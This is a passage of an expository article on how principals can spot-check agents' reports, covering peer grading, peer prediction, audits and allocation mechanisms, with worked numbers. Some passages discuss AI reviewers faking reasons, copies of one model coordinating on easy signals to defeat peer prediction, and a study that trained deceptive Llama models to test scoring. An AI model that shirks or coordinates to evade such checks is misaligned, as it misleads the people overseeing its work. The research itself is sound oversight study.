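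One remedy is to score the reasons as well as the verdict. *Mechanical TA 2* (2021) describes a peer-grading system in which a teaching assistant regrades the chosen assignments and separately marks the students' reviews of them on a 10-point scale. If the engineer could recognise every blind review and give it nothing, effort would add $41 instead of $4, and checking 5% of the verdicts would be enough. But an AI reviewer can write plausible reasons without looking, so the company should ask for evidence that is harder to fake, such as test results the engineer can reproduce.

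### Checking the rarer verdict more often

The company can also make guessing less profitable by checking the two verdicts at different rates. Zarkoob, Fu and Leyton-Brown (2019) work out the best way to do this in *Report-Sensitive Spot-Checking in Peer-Grading Systems*. In their model, a student gives an assignment one of two grades and earns a fixed reward if a check shows that a teaching assistant agrees. Unchecked students earn nothing, so students want to be checked. The agents in the previous section had the opposite incentive, which led them to suppress reports.

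Their main numerical example uses the same proportions as the case with the imperfect engineer. By their formulas, the company should check about 10% of "works" verdicts and 29% of "broken" ones. A reviewer who gives either verdict without examining the repair then earns $3.76 on average. Careful work earns $5.76, which is also $3.76 after the $2 cost of effort, so without a safety margin the two pay the same. With one reviewer per repair, the engineer has to examine only 15% of the repairs, compared with 50% if both verdicts are checked at the same rate. The figure rises to 18% with three reviewers per repair and nearly 24% with ten, because more reviewers make it more likely that at least one says "broken".

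Zarkoob and colleagues prove that no other rule in their model can make effort and honesty each student's best choice, whatever the others do, with fewer examinations. This holds even for rules that take the other students' grades into account. The best rule sometimes leaves a verdict unscored even though the engineer has already examined that repair to check another reviewer. Scoring it would take no extra engineering time, but it would give reviewers who say "works" without looking more chances to earn the reward.

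Much of the saving comes from paying less for the easy answer. The company could give the reviewer the same incentives by checking all verdicts at the same rate of 29% and paying $17.57 for a confirmed "works" and $50 for a confirmed "broken". A company that also wants to pay a flat fee should pay it for checked and unchecked verdicts alike, because otherwise the fee would favour whichever verdict the company checks less often.

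The method also works when 90% of the repairs are sound, a case where equal treatment fails, but the company then has to check 57% of the "broken" verdicts. The company also has to know the true proportion of sound repairs. If it sets the rates for 80% and the figure is really 90%, a reviewer who makes the effort earns only 84 cents more than one who reports "works" without looking, which doesn't cover the $2 the effort costs. The theory also covers only two grades, and Zarkoob and colleagues expect that extending it to more would take a different kind of proof.

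### Paying reviewers for agreeing with each other

*Peer prediction* is meant to work without the engineer. The company asks several reviewers about the same repair and rewards each according to how its answer compares with the others'. In the simplest version, output agreement, a reviewer earns $50 for matching a randomly chosen colleague. If the colleague works carefully, a careful reviewer matches 82% of the time and a guesser 74%. Careful work therefore raises a reviewer's expected reward by $4 and costs $2, so careful work by everyone is an *equilibrium*, meaning that no reviewer gains by guessing while the others work carefully.

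Saying "works" every time is also an equilibrium, and reviewers have more reason to prefer it. If they all do it, their reports always match and each earns $50 per repair. If they all do the work, each earns $41 per repair and spends $2 on effort.

More elaborate versions reward only agreement beyond what would happen by chance. One of them, which Gao and colleagues attribute to Shnayder and colleagues (2016), subtracts the rate at which two reviewers' answers match on different repairs. Reviewers who always say "works" then earn nothing. But reviewers can still coordinate on something that varies between repairs and takes no effort to see, such as the length of the contractor's note. If half the notes are long, reviewers who answer by note length always agree about the same repair and agree half the time about different ones, so they earn $25 on average. Honest reviewers earn about $10,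 before accounting for their effort. Students grading essays could likewise coordinate on length, formatting or the number of grammatical mistakes.

Experiments with people have had mixed results. Gao and colleagues cite three studies in which participants reported truthfully and one, from 2014, in which they settled on uninformative answers. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a review of the field, describes the 2014 experiment, in which workers on an online platform played a simple game that displayed their possible earnings. They reported less truthfully than workers who had no incentive to be truthful, because the payments encouraged them to coordinate on false answers. Telling the truth took no effort in that game, so reviewers have even more reason to coordinate when doing so also saves them work.

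### Combining peer prediction with checks

Gao and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, also rewarding agreement among reviewers does not reduce the number of checks a company needs.

In the model, each agent can judge an item by looking carefully or by glancing. A careful look takes a fixed amount of effort and gives a useful but imperfect signal of quality. A glance takes no effort, and every agent who glances sees the same thing, but it is unrelated to quality. The principal has to choose a payment rule without knowing how the signals are distributed.

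Without checks, no payment rule can guarantee that agents prefer the equilibrium in which everyone makes the effort to obtain the useful signal. The payments depend only on the reports, and a signal that takes less effort to obtain might happen to follow the same statistical pattern. Agents would then earn the same reward for reporting either signal, so they could save effort by reporting the easier one.

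They then compare two schemes that check each report with probability p. The pure scheme pays a constant amount for unchecked reports, while the hybrid pays for them by peer prediction. The theorem requires that, if there were no checks and careful work took no effort, following the low-effort signal would be an equilibrium that paid everyone at least as well as honesty. Under this condition, the hybrid needs at least as high a check rate to make honest work the best equilibrium for everyone as the pure scheme needs to make it each agent's best choice. The pure scheme also gives the stronger guarantee, because an agent does best by working honestly even if all the others are lazy.

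In the reviewer example, the pure scheme needs a check rate of 50%. Suppose the hybrid pays $50 for matching a colleague whenever the engineer doesn't check. Compared with everyone saying "works", careful work by everyone earns each reviewer $4 more on checked verdicts. On unchecked ones it earns $9 less, because careful reviewers sometimes disagree. Honest work is therefore the better equilibrium only if

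4p − 9(1 − p) ≥ 2,

which requires checking 85% of the verdicts. The company could instead try to break up the lazy equilibrium by making it profitable for a single reviewer to start working while the others don't. That takes a check rate of 88%, since a lone careful reviewer disagrees with its colleagues even more often.

Gao and colleagues show that the condition holds for every peer-prediction mechanism they know of that works without advance knowledge of the signals. The result assumes that the low-effort signal is equally likely to take any value and, for some mechanisms, that the scoring rule meets a mild requirement. They also fix the rewards in advance, keep the chance of a check independent of the report, and count only the number of checks as a burden on the principal.

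The result depends most on requiring honest work to be the *best* equilibrium. If the company could rely on reviewers to start out careful and expect the same of each other, output agreement would keep them working in this example without any checks. Relying on that may be reasonable for strangers who each review a few items. It is much riskier for copies of one AI model, which are likely to notice the same superficial features and respond in the same way without communicating.

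### Spot Check Equivalence

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) defend peer prediction in *Spot Check Equivalence*. They say one mechanism motivates effort better than another if it can sustain the same effort with a smaller total payment. They score a mechanism by the share of tasks that a principal who knew all the answers would have to check to motivate effort equally well. A mechanism that scores 1 is as good as checking every task, and one that scores 0 is no better than paying at random.

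In their main simulation, 50 agents each answer 50 multiple-choice questions, with five agents on every question. The error rates come from a real crowdsourcing dataset. Agents compete in a tournament that pays them according to how many others they outscore. When everyone exerts 60% of full effort, the main results are:

- Output agreement, and a variant that pays more for agreeing on uncommon answers, do better than checking 60% of the tasks.
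- Two methods that estimate how strongly agents' answers are related across many tasks do slightly worse than checking 50%. They improve when each agent answers more questions, because the estimates become more accurate.

Peer prediction works much less well when everyone makes little effort, because it then scores each agent against colleagues who are mostly guessing. It is therefore better at maintaining effort in a group that already works hard than at getting a lazy group to start.

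Xu and colleagues attribute the large difference between their results and those of Gao and colleagues to three assumptions in the earlier paper: agents are paid separately for each task, the size of the rewards is fixed, and lazy agents can share a perfectly correlated signal that takes little effort to get.

The first two don't seem to explain much of the difference. Doubling every reward in the reviewer example cuts the check rate to 25% in the pure scheme but only to 77% in the hybrid. A tournament doesn't solve the problem either. If all the reviewers follow the same low-effort signal, they tie and split the prize money without doing the work, so they are still better off than if they all worked.

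The third assumption matters most. In the simulation, agents who make no effort answer at random, independently of one another, and everyone reports whatever they see. The scores therefore measure how well a mechanism detects effort amid noise, not how well it resists coordination. Output agreement scores near the top, even though reviewers can defeat it by always saying "works". Xu and colleagues accept that signals that take little effort to obtain may still be a very strong objection in practice. They give the example of people who judge a language model's answers by how authoritative they sound, which is easier than finding out whether they are true.

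Later mechanisms try to handle low-effort signals directly. Xu and colleagues describe one by Kong and Schoenebeck (2018) that pays hard-working agents for also predicting what the lazy ones will say. It assumes that anyone who has done the work can also see the low-effort signal. *Evaluating LLM-Contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (2025) considers workers who paste in answers from a language model. The principal generates some such answers and rewards workers only for agreement that these answers don't explain. This should work well against shortcuts the principal has anticipated, but it offers less protection against others.

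Peer prediction can also fail because the answers are too coarse. A reviewer may be 60% or 95% sure that a repair works, but the company asks only for "works" or "broken". Frongillo, Kash and Monroe (2025) show in *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* that this mismatch eliminates most of the equilibria in several well-known yes-or-no mechanisms. They propose a more robust mechanism that gives the principal more control over how sure an agent must be before it says yes.

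### Peer prediction with language models

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) apply the idea to language models in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*. Several models answer the same question, and a separate model, the *expert*, scores them without knowing the right answer. The expert first estimates how likely it is that model B would write the answer it did. It then reads model A's answer and estimates again. A's score is

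log Pr(B's answer given A's answer) − log Pr(B's answer).

If reading A's answer raises the expert's estimate from 1% to 4%, A scores log 4, or about 1.4. An informative answer should raise the estimate more than a false or empty one, because a model that knows the truth can often help predict other models' mistakes as well.

Qiu and colleagues prove that honesty by everyone is an equilibrium and that no other equilibrium gives any model a higher reward. The theorem assumes that all the models have the same expectations about one another's answers. If their expectations differ, the result still holds approximately when the pool of models and experts is large and varied. But the theorem also assumes that each model has a single private answer that takes no effort to obtain, so it doesn't rule out the low-effort signals that Gao and colleagues worry about.

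The training experiment started with Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, and fine-tuned it on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it much less accurate. The model was then trained on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer those with high peer-prediction scores over those with low ones. Although the expert had only 135 million parameters, this training restored most of the lost accuracy and worked better than training on the ratings of a judge model, even one with 7 billion parameters. However, only one of the four models that supplied answers was instructed to deceive, so the scores came from a mostly honest group.

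Small experts also did well at telling honest models from deceptive ones. Judge models did worse than chance against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, whereas peer prediction still worked when the deceptive model was more than a hundred times larger than the expert. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a weak expert can't work out the answer by itself and so relies more on what it reads, which means honest answers help it more and false ones do more harm. They found a similar pattern with a model that had not been told to deceive but had learned to mislead people during ordinary training on human feedback.

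The method is less reliable when many of the models are deceptive. With a 7-billion-parameter expert and four models, deceptive models outscored honest ones whenever they made up at least half the group. With a much smaller expert, honest models still scored higher when the group was evenly split, but results were mixed when three of the four were deceptive.

The correlation between a model's average score and its accuracy across topics also varied by subject. It was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge, where higher scores tended to go with lower accuracy.

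The choice of expert can even change whether scores correlate positively or negatively with correctness. In a test on individual answers, the correlation was 0.19 for scores from an expert with half a billion parameters and −0.16 for scores from one with 7 billion. Scores from a 7-billion-parameter judge model had a correlation of 0.24. Qiu and colleagues note that such correlations are low even for good scores, because an answer is either right or wrong, but this doesn't explain a negative correlation.

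These experiments test whether the scores penalise deception, but none of them lets a model save effort by not looking. A company using the method on AI reviewers would therefore have to test it on lazy reviews as well as false ones. Qiu and colleagues recommend choosing the expert by trying several on a small set of tasks with known answers. To do this, the company would have the engineer examine some randomly chosen repairs first, and would repeat the test whenever the reviewers or the kind of repair changed.

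## Checking several agents whose reports feed one decision

When a principal combines many reports into one decision, an agent gains from a lie only if it changes the decision. Suppose a company asks 1,000 employees how much they would use each of two possible sites for a new depot. An employee gains $100 if the company picks the site they prefer, and loses $100 if caught lying. If a lie were certain to change the decision, the company would have to check half the reports to deter lying. If a lie changes the decision only one time in a hundred, the employee gains an average of $1 from it before any penalty, and checking 1% of the reports is enough.

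The company can do better still by waiting until all the reports are in and then checking only the *pivotal* ones, meaning those that changed the decision.

### Checking only the decisive claims

Erlanson and Kleiner show that this is the best approach for a principal who is choosing between a new policy and the status quo, pays for each check, and can't use money to reward or punish agents. Each agent knows how much the policy would help or harm the principal through that agent's part of the business. The agent can vote for or against the policy, and the principal gives the vote a preset weight. Or the agent can claim a specific figure for the help or harm, which the principal counts after subtracting the cost of checking it.

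Suppose a company is deciding whether to buy a new software tool. A check costs $1,000, and a plain vote counts as $2,000 for or against. The sales division claims a benefit of $8,000, which counts as $7,000 in favour. Finance claims a loss of $5,000, which counts as $4,000 against, and legal casts a plain vote against. The total is $1,000 in favour, so the company will buy the tool unless a check reverses the decision.

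A claim is *decisive* if the agent that made it got the decision it wanted and replacing the claim with a plain vote would have reversed that decision. Here only the sales claim is decisive, so the company checks only that claim. If the claim is false, the company doesn't buy the tool.

If the other divisions are honest, no division can gain by lying. A division that would get its way anyway has no reason to lie. Any other division can change the decision only by making a decisive claim, which the company always checks.

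With two agents, a simple formula gives the best weight for a plain vote. If the benefits to supporters are evenly spread between $0 and $10,000 and a check costs $1,000, a plain yes should count for about $3,500. If a check costs $2,000, a plain yes should count for about $4,300. More agents therefore just vote when checks cost more.

The rule is vulnerable when several agents lie together. Suppose the support division also wants the tool, but it and sales would each gain only $1,000. If both vote honestly, the total is $2,000 against buying it. If both claim $8,000, the total is $8,000 in favour, and it would stay positive if either claim were counted as a plain vote. Neither claim is decisive, so the company checks nothing and buys the tool. Sales can't gain by backing out, because the support division's claim would then become decisive and the company would find the lie.

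The company can prevent this by checking claims on the winning side until the decision would stand even if every unchecked claim on that side were counted as a plain vote. If sales and support really would gain $8,000 each, the company has to make one check instead of none.

### Choosing a site

Suppose three branches of a company lie along a road, at kilometres 0, 4 and 10, and each wants a new depot as close as possible. The company wants to minimise the longest distance from any branch to the depot, so it should build halfway between the two outermost branches, at kilometre 5. But the branch at kilometre 0 could claim to be at kilometre −10, which would move the depot to kilometre 0.

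*Who to Trust for Truthfully Maximizing Welfare?* (Fotakis, Tzamos and Zampetakis, 2015) solves this by checking only the two outermost reported locations. If one is false, the company ignores that report and repeats the procedure with the others. When the branch at 0 lies, the company builds halfway between 4 and 10, at kilometre 7, which leaves that branch worse off than if it had been honest. The branch at 4 can influence the location only by claiming to be outermost, and then the company checks its report.

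Two checks are enough for three or more branches, as long as the branches report honestly. If a branch lies, the company's only punishment is to ignore its report, and the branch can still use the depot. Without checks, the best truthful rule that doesn't use chance can make the longest distance to the depot twice as long as necessary.

To place several depots, the company can put the first at any branch and each later one at the branch farthest from the depots already placed. If it checks each branch it picks, which takes one check per depot, the rule is truthful and the longest distance from a branch to its nearest depot is at most twice the minimum possible.

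The checks have to be exact. If the company can't detect errors under 100 metres, an outermost branch can shift the depot by 50 metres.

### Choosing among many outcomes

Fotakis and colleagues extend the idea to any choice among M outcomes. Each agent reports how much it values each outcome, and the principal wants the highest total value, or *welfare*. Their Power mechanism works as follows:

1. Add up the reported values for each outcome and raise each total to a power, ℓ.
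2. Pick an outcome at random, with probability proportional to the result.
3. Draw an agent ℓ times, each time with probability equal to the agent's share of the chosen outcome's total, and check everyone drawn.
4. If they were all truthful, adopt the outcome. Otherwise discard the false reports and start again.

If two sites have totals of 60 and 40, the better one wins 60% of the time when ℓ is 1, 88% when it is 5 and 98% when it is 10. Raising the power ℓ brings the choice closer to the best outcome but takes more checks.

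A liar has no influence on the result. Suppose ℓ is 2, honest agents value a site at 50 in total, and a liar adds 30. The site's weight is 80², or 6,400. Of this, 50², or 2,500, corresponds to the cases where neither draw picks the liar. In the remaining cases, which account for the other 3,900, the principal catches the liar and starts again without it. The liar's report therefore doesn't add to this site's chances or any other site's, so the principal doesn't need to know what the liar was trying to achieve.

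Lying then has the same effect as not taking part, which can occasionally be slightly better than honesty, so the mechanism is only near-truthful. Suppose ℓ is 1, and everyone else values only site A, at 10 in total. If an employee who values A at 1 and B at 0.5 reports this honestly, B gets a 4% chance of being chosen, and the employee's average value falls from 1 to 0.978.

To guarantee a share 1 − ε of the best possible welfare, the principal needs at most ln M/ε checks, where ln is the natural logarithm. Honesty then brings each agent at least the same share, 1 − ε, of what it could get from its best lie. The number of agents does not appear in the formula:

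| Possible outcomes, M | Checks for 90% of the best welfare | Checks for 95% | Checks for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 14 | 70 |
| 10 | 24 | 47 | 231 |
| 1,000 | 70 | 139 | 691 |
| 1,000,000 | 139 | 277 | 1,382 |

A committee that picks 5 of 100 projects has about 75 million possible outcomes, but it can guarantee 90% of the best possible welfare with 182 checks. If only 50 people report, it should check them all. A truthful rule that makes no checks can't guarantee more than 1/M of the best possible welfare, where M is the number of possible outcomes. The committee could get that much by choosing an outcome at random.

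### Why checks must grow with the logarithm

Fotakis and colleagues also prove that no truthful mechanism can guarantee a constant share of the best welfare with fewer than about log M checks. They imagine M large groups, each of which cares about only one outcome. Most members value their group's outcome at almost nothing, but k of them value it at 1, and k is random: it is 0 with probability 1/2, 1 with probability 1/4, 2 with probability 1/8, and so on. The proof then has four steps:

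- Let p(k) be the probability that the principal picks a group's outcome when k members claim to value it at 1. A member who hardly values it can raise this probability from p(k − 1) to p(k) by making the same claim.
- To deter that lie, the principal has to check each of the k claims with probability at least p(k) − p(k − 1). This takes k × [p(k) − p(k − 1)] checks on average.
- Averaging over k and adding up the groups, the expected number of checks is at least half the expected welfare, minus one half.
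- The best outcome's expected welfare grows with log M, because the more groups there are, the larger the largest k tends to be. A mechanism that secures a constant share of it therefore needs checks that grow at the same rate.

With 1,000 outcomes, the best welfare in this example averages about 10.3, so a truthful mechanism that secures 90% of it needs at least 4 checks on average. The Power mechanism makes up to 70 checks. As the number of outcomes grows, both figures grow at the same rate, but a mechanism that needs far fewer checks than the Power mechanism may be possible.

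A principal who wants exact truthfulness has to give something up. One variant sometimes chooses no outcome, needs a number of checks proportional to ln M/ε², and has to check everyone if it finds a lie. Another always chooses an outcome and averages at most ln M/ε checks when each agent's values add up to 1. But its welfare can fall short by ε per agent, which is a lot if even the best outcome has low total welfare.

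The hardest assumption to meet in practice is that the principal can check how much an agent values an outcome. A company can't easily verify an employee's claim that a site is worth $100 to them, though it can verify a branch's address. The method therefore suits decisions where values follow from facts such as distances, sales or the number of people served.

### Giving out prizes with too few checks

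Suppose a government has a fixed number of work permits and wants to give them to the applicants who would contribute most. If it can check everyone it selects, applicants gain nothing by lying. If it has fewer checks than permits, some of those selected go unchecked and, as in the home exam, the weakest applicants have nothing to lose by lying.

Erlanson and Kleiner (2024), in *Optimal allocations with capacity constrained verification*, find the best rule for this case. Their *merit-with-guarantee* rule gives some prizes to the applicants with the highest reports and allocates the rest by lottery, so that weak applicants have something to lose.

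In their example, three applicants compete for two prizes and the principal can check one of them. Each applicant's quality is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Solving their equations for the two cutoffs gives the following rule:

- An applicant who reports more than 0.45 wins a prize if the report is among the top two.
- An applicant who reports between 0.35 and 0.45 wins only if the report is the highest.
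- The principal checks one of these winners, and a liar gets nothing.
- Any remaining prizes go by lottery to the other applicants.

If the reports are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, the first two applicants win and the principal checks one of them, with the higher report slightly more likely to be checked. If they are 0.9, 0.4 and 0.2, the principal checks the first applicant and the other two draw lots for the second prize.

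A weak applicant who is honest has a 35% chance of a prize on average. If the same applicant claims to be perfect, the principal checks the claim 65% of the time, so the chance of keeping a prize is also 35%.

| Rule | Average total quality of the two winners |
|---|---|
| Lottery for both prizes | 1.00 |
| Check the highest report, lottery for the other prize | 1.125 |
| Merit with guarantee | 1.223 |
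| Always the two best applicants | 1.25 |

One check therefore achieves almost 90% of the possible improvement over a lottery. The simpler rule in the second row achieves only half, because it deters lying more strongly than necessary.

But the 35% is only an average over what the other applicants might report. A weak applicant who knew that both rivals were above 0.45 would have no chance in the lottery and would do better to lie. The government should therefore collect applications in secret. Secrecy wouldn't matter under the rule for decisive claims, where an agent whose colleagues are honest does best to be honest too, even if it knows what they will report.

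The number of checks depends on how good a chance the principal gives its weakest applicants. For every claim, the chance of a check has to be at least the chance of winning with that claim minus the guaranteed chance. Adding this up over all applicants gives

checks ≥ prizes − applicants × guaranteed chance.

With 100 prizes and 300 applicants, a guaranteed chance of 10% requires at least 70 checks, and a guaranteed chance of 20% requires at least 40. Unlike the depot, each prize benefits only its winner, so a lie doesn't become less profitable as the number of prizes and applicants grows. Doubling both doubles the minimum number of checks.

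### Dividing a resource

Some resources can be divided into amounts instead of prizes. In the carbon-permit scheme designed by Brzustowski and Erlanson, firms that ask for more than a cutoff enter a pool for random audits. Their worked example has two firms and one audit. If each firm's need is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100 permits, then under one particular measure of the harm from giving a firm the wrong amount, the best scheme is:

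| Permits requested | Chance of an audit | Permits after an audit confirms the request | Permits without an audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 or fewer | 0% | – | 16 |
| 30 | 30% | 30 | 23 |
| 50 | 59% | 50 | 39 |
| 100 | 82% | 100 | 89 |

A firm that makes any false request again gets the cutoff amount on average, here 16 permits. The regulator audits a firm that asks for 30 only if the other asks for less. Secrecy matters here too, because the audit chances are averages over what the other firm might request. If both ask for 100, the regulator can audit each with only a 50% chance. A firm that knew its rival would ask for 100 could falsely ask for 100 too and get 44 permits on average.

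A regulator does better when it shares audits among more firms. Sharing 100 audits among 200 firms works better than assigning one audit to each pair, because the regulator is less likely to have too many large requests in one group and too few in another. In a very large group, only the average audit rate matters, and the scheme becomes the same as one where the regulator can buy any number of audits at a fixed price each. The number of audits must still grow with the number of firms to keep the same rate.

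### Any decision rule, with very large fines

In *Probabilistic Verification for Obviously Strategyproof Mechanisms*, Ferraioli and Ventre (2018) prove that a principal who can impose very large fines can use any decision rule and make only a constant number of checks on average, however many agents there are.

Suppose an outcome is worth between $0 and $100 to each of n agents. Becker's trade-off between probability and punishment implies that a fine of γ times $100 is enough to deter lying if the principal checks each agent with probability 1/γ. The principal then makes n/γ checks on average. With 1,000 agents, that is one check if the fine is $100,000 and ten if it is $10,000.

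Honesty is then the best choice even for an agent who compares the worst outcome after telling the truth with the best outcome after lying. Agents don't have to work out what others will do, and a group can't protect itself by lying together, since each member faces the same chance of a check. But the fine is much larger than it needs to be to keep a well-informed agent honest. If a lie changes the outcome only one time in a hundred, its average gain is at most $1, and a fine of $1,000 is enough for one check.

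The result also requires that the principal can check every agent. Ferraioli and Ventre consider a town that should build a bridge only if enough residents value it highly, although everyone would like it at least a little. They show that honesty passes the same worst-against-best test only if the town can check nearly all residents. While the decision is open, a resident who can't be fined may get a bridge after lying and no bridge after telling the truth. Under a weaker standard of truthfulness, the town might need far fewer checks.

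### No checks when the totals are known

If the teacher in the home exam knows exactly how many students are at each level of competence, she may not need to check anyone. In a scheme by Meir and colleagues, she compares the number of claims at each level with the true number. If no level has too many claims, every student gets the grade they claimed plus a small bonus. Otherwise, she retests everyone who claimed the highest level with too many claims, and grades them by a proper scoring rule.

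Suppose a class has 5 students at 0.9, 10 at 0.7 and 5 at 0.5. If a student at 0.7 claims 0.9, six students claim 0.9 when only five are at that level, so the teacher retests all six. Whenever students exaggerate, the highest level with too many claims must include at least one of them, and that student would have done better to be honest. Meir and colleagues prove that the only equilibrium is for everyone to be honest, in which case the teacher makes no checks. The scheme works without negative grades and even when retakes are noisy.

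But the incentive can be weak. If the bonus is 0.1, a student at 0.7 might average 0.79 by claiming 0.9 and 0.80 by reporting truthfully. The teacher also has to know exactly how many students are at each level. If five students are at 0.9 and she thinks there are six, one other student can falsely claim 0.9 without a retest. If she thinks there are four, she will retest the five honest students. Meir and colleagues call the scheme a "toy mechanism" and accept that a principal is unlikely to have such exact information.

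### How the number of checks scales

The figures below are for honest agents. Some of the schemes need more checks once the principal finds a lie.

| Setting | Number of checks | What it depends on | What must be assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| New policy or status quo | One for each decisive claim | How close the decision is | Exact checks; agents don't lie together |
| Depots, keeping the longest distance short | 2 for one depot; otherwise one per depot | Number of depots | Exact checks of location |
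| One of M outcomes, near-truthful | At most ln M/ε | Number of outcomes and the share of welfare the principal will give up | Exact checks of how much agents value outcomes |
| Prizes | At least prizes − applicants × guaranteed chance | Number of prizes and the chance given to weak applicants | Exact checks; secret applications; known distribution of quality |
| Amounts of a divisible resource | A share of the agents | Number of agents and how far allocations may differ from needs | Exact checks; secret requests; known distribution of needs |
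| Any decision rule | n/γ on average, which can be as low as 1 | Size of the fine | Fines that grow with the number of agents; everyone can be checked |
| Grades when the totals are known | 0 | Nothing, if everyone is honest | Exact number of agents at each level |

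## Checking an agent that reports again and again

A principal who cannot fine an agent can still stop hiring it. Suppose the company sends the contractor its 1,000 repairs one at a time, and each repair is worth $10 more to the contractor than what it could earn elsewhere in the same time. If the company finds a false report, it lets the contractor keep the money for that repair but sends it no more repairs. Getting caught early in the contract therefore costs the contractor nearly $10,000.

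### How the value of future work sets the check rate

Suppose a false "done" gains the contractor G, each later repair is worth v, and R repairs remain after this one. A caught contractor keeps G but loses future work worth R × v, so its net loss, L, is Rv − G. The earlier condition for a single report, p ≥ G/(G + L), then becomes

p ≥ G/(Rv).

If G is $50 and v is $10, the required rate is 5/R. The company checks the first report with a probability of only 0.5%. The rate rises to 5% when 100 repairs remain, 50% when 10 remain and 100% when 5 remain. After that, the remaining work is worth less than the lie, and even a certain check may not deter it. (The formula counts only what an honest contractor would earn. A caught contractor also loses the chance to lie later, so the true threshold is somewhat lower.)

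At report t of T, T − t repairs remain, so the expected number of checks over the whole contract is G/v times the sum of 1/(T − t). That sum is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on, which is close to the natural logarithm of T. The company makes about the same number of checks each time the remaining work halves. It makes about 3.5 checks between 1,000 and 500 repairs remaining, and about 3.5 more between 500 and 250, because there are half as many reports but it checks them at twice the rate. Doubling the length of the contract therefore adds only about 3.5 checks.

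| Repairs in the contract | Expected checks | Share of reports checked |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 20% |
| 1,000 | 32 | 3.2% |
| 10,000 | 44 | 0.4% |
| 100,000 | 55 | 0.06% |

(The figures include checking all of the last five reports.)

If the company instead spread 32 checks evenly over 1,000 reports, it could guarantee honesty only until about 156 repairs remained. To guarantee honesty in all but the last five reports at a fixed rate, it would have to check every report.

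The saving depends on how much the contractor values distant work. If it values each repair 1% less than the one before, all its future work is never worth more than $990 to it, so the check rate can't fall below about 5%. The company then needs about 71 checks for 1,000 repairs instead of 32, and about 525 for 10,000 instead of 44. If the contract instead has no fixed end but a 1% chance of stopping after each repair, the company needs a constant rate of about 5%. However, such a contract avoids a final stretch in which the contractor runs out of future work to lose.

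Permanent exclusion is a harsh response to a false alarm. If 1% of checks on honest reports wrongly indicate a lie, an honest contractor facing 32 checks has a 27% chance of losing the contract. The contractor loses only about 5% of its profit on average, because most of the checks come when little work remains. As before, a second engineer should confirm any apparent lie.

### When the principal doesn't know what the future is worth

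When several agents compete for the same work, each agent's future depends on how often it would beat the others, and the principal may not know how often that is. *Non-Monetary Mechanism Design without Priors* (Dai, Blanchard and Jaillet, 2025) studies a planner who gives a resource, such as computing time inside a non-profit organisation, to one of K agents in each of T rounds. Each agent's value for the resource lies between 0 and 1 and varies from round to round. The agents know how one another's values are distributed, but the planner doesn't.

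The agents report how much they value the resource, and the agent with the highest report receives it. The planner can then pay for an audit that reveals the winner's true value, but it cannot charge money or take the resource back. Its only penalty is to ignore a liar in all later rounds. It wants to make few audits and lose little welfare compared with always giving the resource to the agent who values it most.

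If the planner audits each winner with the same probability p, then over T rounds with K agents it makes pT audits on average and loses at most K(K − 1)/p in welfare. With 5 agents, 10,000 rounds and an audit probability of 1%, it makes 100 audits on average and loses at most 2,000.

A planner who knew the agents better could vary the audit rate. Let μ be an agent's average gain per round when everyone is honest, counting the rounds it doesn't win as zero. A lie can gain the agent at most 1, so the planner audits its wins with probability 1/((T − t)μ), capped at 1. An agent who seldom wins has little to lose, so the planner audits its wins at a high rate, but there are few of them to audit. The planner makes at most about (K/c) × ln T audits in total, where c is the lowest value at which anyone wins. Near the end, agents with less than 1 left to gain may still lie, but the planner audits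 every win of theirs, so each can win only one round by lying.

The difficulty is that the planner has to learn μ from agents who would benefit if it got the figure wrong. The paper's algorithm, AdaAudit, avoids using the reported values for this, because they are easy to inflate, and counts wins instead. It works as follows:

1. Until the planner has an estimate for an agent, it audits every win by that agent.
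2. After such a win, it announces the share of rounds the agent has won since the last exclusion, and asks all the agents whether this figure is badly wrong.
3. If anyone objects, it keeps counting. If nobody does, it adopts the figure, q, and audits the agent's later wins with probability 4(1 + K²)/((T − t)qc), or 1 if that is higher.
4. If an audit shows that a winner overstated its value, the planner excludes that agent and estimates everyone else's chances afresh.

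The objections work because a wrong estimate always harms someone. If the estimate is too high, the planner audits the agent too rarely, and the agent's rivals may lose rounds to its lies. If it is too low, the planner audits the agent too often. In the equilibrium that Dai and colleagues analyse, agents object when an estimate is more than four times too high or too low, and the factor of 4 in the audit rate allows for errors within that range. The factor of 1 + K² covers the gain from a lie and uncertainty about how much other agents' behaviour will change the liar's future.

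Collecting more data would not fully replace the objections, because an agent can behave honestly at first and start lying only if the estimate seems likely to go wrong. In the paper's illustration, this raises the possible failure rate over T rounds from 1/T to 1/√T, which for 10,000 rounds is an increase from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100.

Dai and colleagues prove that AdaAudit has an equilibrium in which the planner loses at most K² in welfare, regardless of the number of rounds, T, and the average number of audits grows no faster than K³ log T/c. The result requires that at least one agent's value never falls below c and that the planner knows c.

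The constants in AdaAudit's audit rate affect how many audits it saves in practice. Suppose five agents are equally likely to win, c is 0.5 and the estimates are exact. The audit rate is then 1,040 divided by the number of rounds remaining. Not counting audits for estimation, the planner makes about 3,400 audits in 10,000 rounds and about 8,200 in a million. With a fixed rate, guaranteeing the same maximum welfare loss of 25 would require auditing 80% of rounds. AdaAudit therefore saves many audits in very long relationships, but with 1,000 rounds or fewer, this planner would audit every winner.

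AdaAudit's guarantee is also weaker in one respect than the guarantee for a fixed rate, which holds in every equilibrium. The paper shows only that AdaAudit has a good equilibrium, and agents might settle on a different one.

Dai and colleagues prove that for some distributions of values, any scheme must lose welfare in proportion to K. They also prove that below some constant number of audits, the loss can grow at least as fast as √(T/log T). A larger constant number of audits might prevent this, so they have not shown that log T audits are necessary.

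AdaAudit can still work when agents distort audits by a limited amount. If everyone can add up to 0.1 to the audited value, everyone adds 0.1 to their report, and the same agent still wins. Random errors do more damage because they can exclude honest agents. If each audit has a probability ε of giving an arbitrary result, the extra welfare loss can be as large as a multiple of εK³T log T/c, and honesty is only approximately each agent's best choice.

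### When checks provide information but no deterrence

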